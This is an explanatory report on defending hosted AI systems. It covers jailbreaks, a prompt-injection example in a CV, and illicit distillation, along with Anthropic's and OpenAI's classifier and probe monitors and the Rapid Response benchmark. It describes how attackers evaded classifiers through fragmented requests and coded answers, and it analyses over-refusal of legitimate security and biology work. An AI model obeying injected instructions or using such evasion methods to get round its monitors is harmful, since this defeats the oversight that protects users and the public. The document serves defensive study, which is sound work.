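# Monitoring, Threat Intelligence and Incident Response for Generative AI Systems

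## Terms and the basic cycle of defence

Generative AI systems produce text, images or computer code in response to a request, called a prompt. The best-known systems, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on servers their makers control. Anyone who uses or abuses these systems has to send requests through those servers, so the company can monitor the traffic, close an account, or change the safeguards for every user at once.

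Defending a live system involves three activities. Monitoring means continuously examining requests, answers and account behaviour for signs of attack. Threat intelligence is organised knowledge of who is attacking, how and why. Incident response means confirming, containing and repairing a security failure, and learning from it. All three come from ordinary computer security, but applying them to language models is difficult, partly because these models fail and are repaired differently from ordinary software.

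Companies use several layers of safeguards. They train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons. Many add a safety classifier, a separate automated system that flags prompts or answers as harmful and can block them. Some also use probes, small detectors that monitor a model's internal activity instead of its text. A false positive occurs when a detector flags or blocks a harmless request. To find weaknesses in these safeguards before outsiders do, companies pay for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

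### Attacks on a model

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Suppose a bookshop's assistant is told never to reveal how a novel ends. It refuses a customer who asks outright. The customer then asks for a letter in which one of the characters looks back on the last chapter, and the assistant writes it and reveals the ending, without the customer having broken into the system. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak by its aim of getting round restrictions on a model's output, and places it among attacks by the system's own user.

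The same customer could have asked for a diary entry, a radio play, or the letter in Portuguese. These requests form a jailbreak family because they all use the same trick of hiding the question inside a piece of fiction. Blocking the letter achieves little if the diary entry still works. A universal jailbreak is a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and its danger depends on that range rather than on how many wordings it has.

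A prompt injection is a set of instructions that a third party hides in something a model reads, such as a web page or email, to make the model act against its user's interests. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model obeys, the recruiter is the victim of an attack that required no access to the recruiter's system. Specialists often call this *indirect* prompt injection, because some also use "prompt injection" for instructions that users type in themselves.

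Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes illicit when someone collects answers from another company's model in bulk, against its terms of use, to train a rival. For example, a recipe website might open five hundred accounts under invented names with a competitor's cooking assistant and train its own assistant on a million of the replies. Illicit distillation does not involve bypassing the model's refusals, since each question can be harmless on its own.

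That last feature makes distillation hard to spot. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), likewise objected to covert distillation at scale, though they accepted distillation as a legitimate technique. It is less clear how much the practice matters. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models further.

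### Attacks with a model

In all of these cases the model is the target. A fraudster who has an assistant write convincing scam emails is instead using a model to attack other people. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) call the two situations "AI as the object" and "AI as the subject". They list prompt injection, model theft and tampering with training data under the first, and criminal misuse, state misuse and malfunction under the second. A threat actor is a person or group that attacks a system or misuses it to attack others, and can appear in either category.

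The distinction between attacking an AI system and using one to attack others is useful, but some incidents involve both. A criminal who jailbreaks a model to plan a break-in does both in the same conversation. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, offers a sensible rule for such cases: if a hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve, that is a security incident, whatever else it may be. Practitioners still classify the same events differently. Google's Kumakaw, in *Expect the unexpected*, groups prompt injection with AI-enabled phishing as a cyber incident that AI makes worse, whereas Raunak and Cihon count prompt injection as an attack on the AI itself. The classification matters because it may determine which team handles the alert.

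### How monitoring, intelligence and response connect

Monitoring can happen live, while a model is answering, or offline, when stored conversations are analysed afterwards. Offline monitoring looks for patterns that no single message shows, as the recipe-site case would require. Both kinds need good records. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends logging the documents a model retrieved, its tool requests, the model version and the detectors' results, as well as the conversation text. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal one early.

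An alert, though, is only a reason to investigate. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* describes a jailbreak flag as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. It says that more than 50 uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant by one person in an hour are worth checking, even though automated workflows can produce the same pattern.

This caution matters because even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are real attacks. If its detector catches 95 of them and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one flag in a hundred will be a real attack.

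Threat intelligence helps analysts find the 95. They look for what the suspicious accounts have in common, such as payment details, phrasing or an apparent goal, and work out whether they are facing a bored teenager or an organised group. Responders need to know this because banning one account won't stop a group that holds two hundred. Responders then pass what they learn during the cleanup to the people who build the detectors. Microsoft describes this loop in its own incident work. Its responders report each new tactic to its intelligence team, and the findings are used to create new detections and improve playbooks. Microsoft's page promotes one of its services, but the reasoning would hold for any provider.

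### Sharing, reporting and response

Organisations also have to share information with each other, and people often use three terms for this interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them. The Forum is an association of large AI developers, and its members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025.

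| | Who tells whom | When | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Developers, researchers and governments tell one another | Continuously, usually ahead of any incident | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | Typically a company tells a designated authority | After a qualifying incident, within a set period | Official awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | The company's own teams work with affected parties and outside help | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Containment and repair |

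Reporting is usually a legal duty that starts when an event crosses a defined threshold. Near misses and odd signals mostly fall below it, and the Frontier Model Forum would have companies share those through voluntary channels. For example, a developer whose red team finds a new jailbreak before any attacker does may not have to report it but can still share what it learned. The Forum warns against mixing reporting with sharing, because companies will tell competitors less about weaknesses if doing so could trigger a duty to tell a regulator. It also points out that a law requiring reports does not give anyone the capacity to act on them.

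The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Reporting laws are likely to cover such firms, so the Forum has a stake in the narrow definitions and unhurried deadlines it prefers. The three-way distinction is sound whether or not one accepts those recommendations.

### The standard response cycle

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third and current revision of NIST Special Publication 800-61, the US government's general guidance on handling computer security incidents. It defines an *event* as anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login. An *incident* is an occurrence that endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that breaks or imminently threatens to break the law, security policies or acceptable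 use policies.

A jailbreak fits the second half of that definition when it breaks the provider's usage rules. The definition is harder to apply to AI agents, meaning models that take actions such as sending email or running code. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing definition does not suit an agent that has permission to act and causes harm anyway.

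The traditional cycle has six steps: prepare, detect, analyse, contain, recover, learn. At the bookshop it might go like this.

- **Prepare.** The owner decides in advance who may switch the assistant off and which conversations to keep.
- **Detect.** An alert goes off because the assistant has started mentioning last chapters.
- **Analyse.** Staff read the conversations and recognise the fiction trick.
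- **Contain.** They turn off creative writing for the afternoon.
- **Recover.** They turn it back on once a better detector is running.
- **Learn.** They add letters, diaries and radio plays to the tests that every later version must pass.

These steps follow the 2012 edition of the guidance, which drew them as a circle of four phases. Nelson and colleagues replaced the circle with a model of six functions. They write that incidents in 2012 were relatively rare and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two, so it made sense to hold the review at the end. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. In the current model, Govern, Identify and Protect are ongoing preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover are the response itself. Organisations use lessons from all six to improve continuously, and staff should often share those lessons as soon as they learn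 them.

The new edition also leaves out detailed instructions for carrying out a response, because those details change too quickly for a fixed document. NIST has not settled whether the framework is enough for AI. Raunak and Cihon raised the question at their workshop in May 2026 and announced two strands of work, one on attacks against AI and the other on misuse and malfunction.

### Why a model is harder to repair than software

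Conventional software repair depends on reproducing the fault. A responder gives the program the same input, gets the same bad output, traces it to a line of code and corrects that line. Running the input again then shows that the fault is gone. Such a repair can be complete, as it is for SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A vulnerable site inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command, which lets the visitor add commands of their own. Parameterised queries fix this by keeping the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never treats that text as an instruction.

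Language models have no such separation between instructions and data. David C explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks some of that text as instructions and the rest as data. Developers can train a model to favour the instructions, or label the data, but the underlying technology still lacks the distinction. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

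Fixing software is messier than this contrast can make it sound. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and safer defaults spread only after a decade of breaches. A company that hosts its own model doesn't have to persuade thousands of website owners to install a fix, but it has no complete fix to install.

The same prompt can draw a refusal today and a harmful answer tomorrow, so testers use an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output. If a jailbreak has a 3% success rate and each try is independent, someone who tries it 50 times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who tries it 20 times after a repair that did nothing has a 54% chance of seeing no successes. In its advice on AI incidents, Microsoft's security team therefore calls for a watch period after each repair, with sustained testing under varied conditions instead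 of a single pass.

Attacks are also written in ordinary language, so when a filter blocks one known phrase, attackers can paraphrase it endlessly. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* therefore divides the repair into three stages. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs and restrict access. Over the first day, they extend the block to variants of the same jailbreak. Fixing the source of the problem, for example by updating a classifier or adjusting the model, takes days or weeks.

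*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists simpler remedies for some incidents, including changing tool permissions, deleting memory entries and returning to an earlier model version. A lasting fix for a jailbreak, however, usually requires retraining a detector or the model itself. NIST notes that detection systems can also be attacked and may fail in the same places as the models they monitor, so a new detector does not guarantee protection.

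Retraining can also make a detector block more harmless requests. Suppose the engineers at the invented service with 10 million requests a day make their detector stricter, so that it catches 99 of the 100 daily attacks instead of 95 but wrongly blocks two harmless requests in a thousand instead of one. It would then stop four more attacks a day and block about 10,000 more harmless requests. At the bookshop, one of those would be the teacher's request for a letter from a fictional character to read out in class.

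## Monitoring live traffic on Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic and OpenAI run several checks on each request, each examining something different: the conversation, the model's internal activity, the text of the answer, or weeks of an account's history. Every check misses some attacks, so how well they work together depends on whether they all miss the same ones and how much harmless use they block.

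### One request, layer by layer

The first safeguard against misuse is the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. If a user asks for code to break into a hospital's booking system and says it is a prop for a thriller, the model can often recognise the harmful purpose and offer something safer, because it already has to infer the user's intent to answer any request. Most jailbreaks target this layer.

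OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company generated the prompts with attacker models instructed to defeat past GPT models. Even so, with the other safeguards switched off, about one attack in twelve got past Astra's own training.

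Refusal training can also fail without users noticing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity group's tests of a later model with OpenAI's biological classifiers disabled. One early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused the same requests, so an ordinary user would have seen nothing wrong. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The case is good evidence for having more than one layer of safeguards, but it also shows that the other safeguards can hide a failure in refusal training until somebody tests the model without them.

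While the model writes its answer, a probe reads its activations, the numbers the model computes internally at each token. The user of the thriller prompt chooses every word of the request and can steer the wording of the reply, but has much less direct control over those numbers. Probes also need very little extra computation, because the model has already done most of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Google's open Gemma models in which the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

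Input text classifiers read the prompt, while output text classifiers read the answer as it is generated. An output classifier can stop an answer partway, which helps when an innocent-looking prompt produces a harmful reply. Many systems add a slower second check that examines only the exchanges a faster detector has flagged.

All of these can fail when no single conversation is harmful. Our thriller writer might ask on Monday how booking software stores passwords, and on Thursday, from another account, how to test a login page. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users like this, who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. Offline monitoring can connect the two requests. It runs too late to stop the answers it examines, but it may stop later ones.

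The last layer acts on the account. OpenAI sends an account that crosses a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, whose review can begin a human investigation of a campaign. The company may then add monitoring, restrict access to biological or cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Developers of apps built on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

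An account's history also affects how the live layers handle its requests. For higher-risk accounts, OpenAI sets Astra to refuse a wider range of requests and gives the monitors more of the surrounding context. An honest security researcher with an unusual history will therefore be refused more often than a new user asking the same question.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published the first version of its current approach in early 2025, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025). Sharma and colleagues started from a "constitution", a written set of categories of harmful and permissible content, and used it to generate large amounts of artificial training data. They added harmless prompts and answers to keep false positives down. When a new threat appears, engineers can revise the categories, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

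The 2025 system had an output classifier, which provided much of the protection against universal jailbreaks, and an input classifier to catch attempts to get around the output classifier. Red teamers spent thousands of hours attacking the design. Cunningham and colleagues report that it required 23% more computing and had a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic, and they say these limited its practical use.

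They began by attacking the old design further and found two weaknesses. Some attackers scattered a request in harmless-looking fragments through a longer text and had the model reassemble it. Others got the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent to anyone who had not read the prompt. Each classifier judged only half of the exchange.

Disguises like these worsen the answers an attacker gets. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, but only 32.3% when it had to work through one such disguise and 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because the gap between the two lower scores suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces performance even less.

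Their first fix was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the old pair. They then put a smaller classifier in front, so that the exchange classifier handled only about 10% of traffic, and finally replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

To compare these systems, Anthropic gave red teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table gives the results Cunningham and colleagues reported, with the cost of the older design set at 100.

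| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs the probe on every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, it combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the external classifier's, weighted 0.45. Anthropic measured the refusal rate in a shadow deployment on real traffic during December 2025. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail.

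The probe scores every token, but its training labels cover whole exchanges, which complicated its training. Two conversations may open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may later turn dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that shared opening a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so a harmless opening counts for little. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from getting a whole answer flagged.

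Combining the probe with a classifier worked because the two tended to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the pair missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than two external classifiers did together. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is one reason not to rely on it alone.

The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in computing cost, is relative to the exchange classifier, an intermediate system that was itself expensive. Compared with the older design, the new one still reduces the cost almost 30-fold. If the older design added around 23% to the computing bill, the new one would add less than 1%.

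The other improvements are less clear. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but a system of the older design that the company ran for comparison had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the drop therefore came before the new architecture, and the two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The evidence on robustness is also thin, because the final system's score rests on a single successful attack. A second would have doubled its vulnerability rate and put it slightly above the two-stage system's. According to a footnote, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

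### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's system for GPT-6 Astra has a similar structure but a different first step. Fast classifiers check whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, whatever the user's intentions. If any classifier flags the message, it goes to a model OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, which is trained to classify the answer using a written taxonomy of threats and block it if it falls in a high-risk category.

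Cunningham and colleagues drew the same contrast, noting that the first stage of OpenAI's 2025 systems looked for a topic, while their own first stage looked for a jailbreak. To get past a topic filter, an attacker has to hide the whole subject, which ought to be harder than hiding a motive. But a topic filter may also send a biology student's revision question to the second stage, so the safety reasoner has more innocent traffic to sort.

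For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, its name for probes. If the model's internal activity suggests that a harmful passage is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen and runs a separate check on it, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. If the classifier raises a false alarm, an honest user gets a delay instead of a refusal. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models.

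For biology, OpenAI also tries to stop its layers from failing together by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers. It is harder to judge from outside how well the layers perform as a whole, but OpenAI's system card reports one useful test by SecureBio. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the benign requests, down from 99%. Both changes are what one would expect from a stricter system, though these were test questions and not everyday traffic.

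Red teaming produced mixed results here too. Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's automated search, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). OpenAI says it added mitigations for them.

### What a second stage buys

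A second stage eases the problem of rare attacks, which leave even a good detector raising mostly false alarms. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from either company. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations and 1 in 100,000 is malicious, which makes 1,000. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations gives:

- 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 true flags
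- about 100 million × 0.001 = 100,000 false flags

No team of reviewers could read all of those carefully. Now add a second stage that keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones:

- 950 × 0.90 = 855 true flags
- 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 false flags

Nearly half of the remaining 1,855 flags are now real attacks, up from fewer than one in a hundred. But the second stage misses 95 attacks in addition to the 50 that the first detector missed, so 145 of the original 1,000 get through. The second stage can be slow because it examines only about 0.1% of all traffic.

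This calculation assumes that the second stage can filter out the first stage's mistakes. If both stages respond to the same alarming words, the second will also flag most of the false positives, and the benefit disappears. It therefore matters that Anthropic's probe and classifier make different errors.

A first stage that only escalates exchanges can also flag much more traffic than one that blocks them. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system refuses 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. But even at that rate, 100 million exchanges would produce 50,000 refusals. If only 1,000 of those exchanges were malicious, at least 98% of the refusals would fall on harmless requests. A company may accept that share of mistakes when each one blocks a single reply, but refusals this unreliable would be a terrible basis for banning accounts. OpenAI sensibly looks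 at a variety of signals about an account before it suspends or bans anyone.

### Fable 5's categories and its safety margin

Monitoring is harder in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A request to search a program for flaws can look the same whether the user intends to repair them or exploit them. When Anthropic brought its Claude Fable 5 model back into service in 2026, it published the four categories that the model's cyber classifiers are supposed to distinguish.

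| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until it can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
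| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying existing malware | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

Penetration testers break into systems with the owners' permission, and Anthropic accepts that high-risk requests like theirs are part of security professionals' daily work. Legitimate and criminal requests differ in who is asking and with what authority, and a classifier that reads only the text of a request usually can't determine either.

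The blocks in the third row are deliberate. Anthropic sets the classifier to let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. Anthropic calls the mostly harmless requests that this blocks the "safety margin". A wider margin makes Anthropic more confident of catching dangerous requests that resemble safe ones, but it also produces more false positives. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so when Fable 5 refuses to scan a public website, the classifier may be working as Anthropic intended.

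The boundary also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow the search once they can. The same request could therefore be off limits one month and acceptable a few months later, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

### Legitimate work that gets blocked

One objection to these systems is that they mostly obstruct people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI tested Astra on defensive security tasks with its standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted users. Legitimate testers without vetted access lose nearly all of Astra's help with these tasks. On tasks that required a working demonstration of a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised red teaming, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

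OpenAI acknowledged before the launch that it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and that they might interrupt long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It is responding by continuing to adjust the safeguards and widening vetted access in phases. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. Vetting addresses the right problem because it uses information about the person that is unavailable to text classifiers, but it does little for an independent researcher who is still waiting for approval.

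Anthropic defends its margin by arguing that a wrongly refused question wastes some of a defender's time, while a missed attack could do serious damage. This is persuasive for ransomware but weaker for the low-risk category, where Anthropic itself says that the activities tend towards defence and that it doesn't consider them highly concerning. Refusing to find a flaw that any other tool can find barely hinders an attacker. The remaining argument is that the margin catches high-risk requests that look like low-risk ones. Whether this justifies blocking "a large fraction" of the category depends on how many such requests there are and how soon Anthropic can build a classifier that tells them apart.

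### Stored conversations and the 30-day rule

Offline monitoring requires stored prompts and answers, which led to a dispute with business customers. Many of them had zero data retention, which means the AI company doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. Starting with Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic required at least 30 days' storage for its most capable models. It would then delete the data automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty required keeping it longer. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations for safety purposes.

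Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and immediately discards it will miss the pattern. Some of the misuse Anthropic had found involved stolen business credentials, whose use is hard to notice without a record of normal use. The company says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will.

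OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. Astra's system card describes a similar limit in a different monitor, which looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. When requests arrive through OpenAI's developer interface without a persistent conversation identifier, that monitor can examine each request but cannot connect them or automatically pause the conversation.

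Customers objected mainly because of their own obligations. Banks, law firms and drug companies handle material that only certain people may see, and letting another company store it can mean new contracts and notices to clients. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also raised concerns about government access, and noted that the 30-day window lined up with a White House order on sharing models with the government before release. That order covers models, not customers' conversations, so the overlap proves little. The exception for legal duties is a better reason for concern, since a company can hand over only the text it has kept.

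On 19 August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which uses automated systems to look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. The content stays in storage the customer controls. An option still under development would instead keep it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a problem but cannot read the conversation unless the customer shares it for an appeal or investigation.

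Anthropic changed course about two weeks later. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as a retreat under pressure from businesses. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic that customers can keep in their own cloud storage. The systems send flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Eligible customers got zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready.

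The 30-day rule remained the default and Anthropic still applied it to Fable 5.2, with the alternative arriving in phases from autumn 2026, so "drops" overstates the change. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, customers with zero retention elsewhere could switch on storage for a single workspace and use the restricted models there. OpenAI's promise also has conditions. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention, and customers who combine zero retention with Private Safety Processing must set up their own storage.

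Both schemes still store the conversations but give the customer control over who can read them. That meets most of the privacy objection, but it also weakens the defence. According to Forrester, Anthropic said it kept data partly to find new jailbreaks and reduce false positives, and both are harder when the company's own analysts can't read the examples.

Sending the flags to the customer also works only if the customer is honest. A bank will want to know that someone has stolen its credentials, but a front company that opened its account to attack others would learn that the monitoring had detected it. OpenAI at least receives the type and severity of each alert and can act on them. In Anthropic's description, the customer's own staff handle each flag once it arrives, so this approach depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic chooses which customers to admit.

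## The Rapid Response experiment

When monitoring finds a successful jailbreak, engineers usually have only one or two examples, and blocking those doesn't stop other attacks from the same family. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block the whole family after seeing only a handful of attacks.

Peng and colleagues started from the poor record of defences meant to stop every attack. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best new protections for language models within hours of release. In image recognition, a decade of work and thousands of papers on resisting doctored images had produced what the security researcher Nicholas Carlini called "limited progress". Peng's team therefore proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and focus on detecting and blocking them quickly. Antivirus companies have long worked this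 way. Anthropic, which employed some of the researchers and helped fund the work, later adopted the method.

### From one example to a thousand

At the bookshop, where a customer got the assistant to reveal an ending inside a fictional letter, the procedure would go like this:

1. Staff find a stored conversation in which the letter trick worked.
2. They show it to a language model and ask for many more requests that use the same trick to get something else, such as the murderer's name in a crime novel. Peng and colleagues call this step *proliferation*.
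3. They update the defence with the original attack, the variants and a stock of harmless requests.
4. They test it on new attacks that use the same trick, on altered versions such as the letter in Portuguese, and on ordinary customers' questions.

Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 1,000 variants for each attack strategy. It first summarised how the original attack worked, then applied the same strategy to a different harmful goal. Many variants were flawed. One that should have asked for bomb-making instructions asked how to build an emergency warning device from household items. The method still worked well.

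### What the benchmark measured

To compare defences, the researchers built RapidResponseBench, a public benchmark with six published jailbreak strategies. Some strategies hide a harmful request inside another task, some approach it gradually over several messages, and others rewrite it until the model complies. Each strategy also has an altered version, which simulates an attacker who has adapted to the new defence. The training attacks, the unaltered test attacks and the altered test attacks each used a different set of 100 harmful requests, so a defence could not succeed by memorising the requests.

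The target models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that reads only the prompt, guarded each model. Peng and colleagues assumed that a company could recognise a harmful answer afterwards but not while the model was writing it. Anthropic and OpenAI now use output classifiers, which make their systems less dependent on this assumption.

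The researchers compared five ways of using the examples.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Guard Fine-tuning | Retrains the classifier on attacks, variants and harmless prompts | Best on both familiar and altered attacks |
| Regex | Has a model write text patterns, then blocks any prompt that matches one | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
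| Embedding | Converts prompts into lists of numbers and trains a simple statistical classifier on them | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
| Guard Few-shot | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a prompt | Kept more of its effect on altered attacks than Regex or Embedding |
| Defense Prompt | Adds a reminder to the user's prompt that steers the model away from the attack | Sometimes did better on altered attacks than on familiar ones |

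After seeing one example of each strategy, Guard Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on familiar attacks and 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on altered ones. The result on altered attacks is the better guide to live use, because blocked attackers will usually try something slightly different. Regex also reduced the success rate more than 15-fold on familiar attacks after one example, but its text patterns catch only particular wording.

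Even the altered attacks were versions of strategies the defence had already seen. The benchmark therefore measures how well a repair covers a known jailbreak family, and a good score is no evidence that the defence would stop attacks from a new family.

### What the variants contributed

After Guard Fine-tuning with no variants, familiar and altered attacks had an average success rate of 12%. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. When they had fewer variants, the researchers repeated examples to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of examples and not from the amount of training.

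The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Across models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, moving from the weakest to the strongest cut Guard Fine-tuning's attack success rate by about 40%, though not steadily. The other defences barely benefited. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from generating many variants with a mid-sized model than a few with a very large one.

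All five defences refused more harmless requests after the update. Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. Guard Fine-tuning's was minimal, but two features of the test favoured that small increase. The researchers set the retrained classifier's threshold to match the original refusal rate on the training data. They also took the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They acknowledge that some of the improvement probably came from the classifier adapting to WildChat. A company's own customers may ask questions quite different from those in WildChat.

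### Anthropic's version

Anthropic began using the method in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it designed for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's policy required it to show that it could find and repair jailbreaks promptly. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists jailbreak proliferation among the company's response techniques and cites this research as an important reason for believing that fast repair is feasible.

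Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming of the company's classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variants from the first half, trained a classifier on those variants and tested it on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than RapidResponseBench because the later prompts came from people who were still trying to beat the system. However, both halves came from the same red-teaming data, so a new group of attackers might have done better against the updated classifier.

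Anthropic also reports that false positives on one set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, or roughly one more refusal for every 28 questions. Anthropic thinks the classifier had started to block general biology and expects that more examples of harmless advanced biology would correct this. A small average increase in refusals across ordinary chat could hide a larger one for biologists, so developers need to measure refusals separately for the people whose work most resembles the attack.

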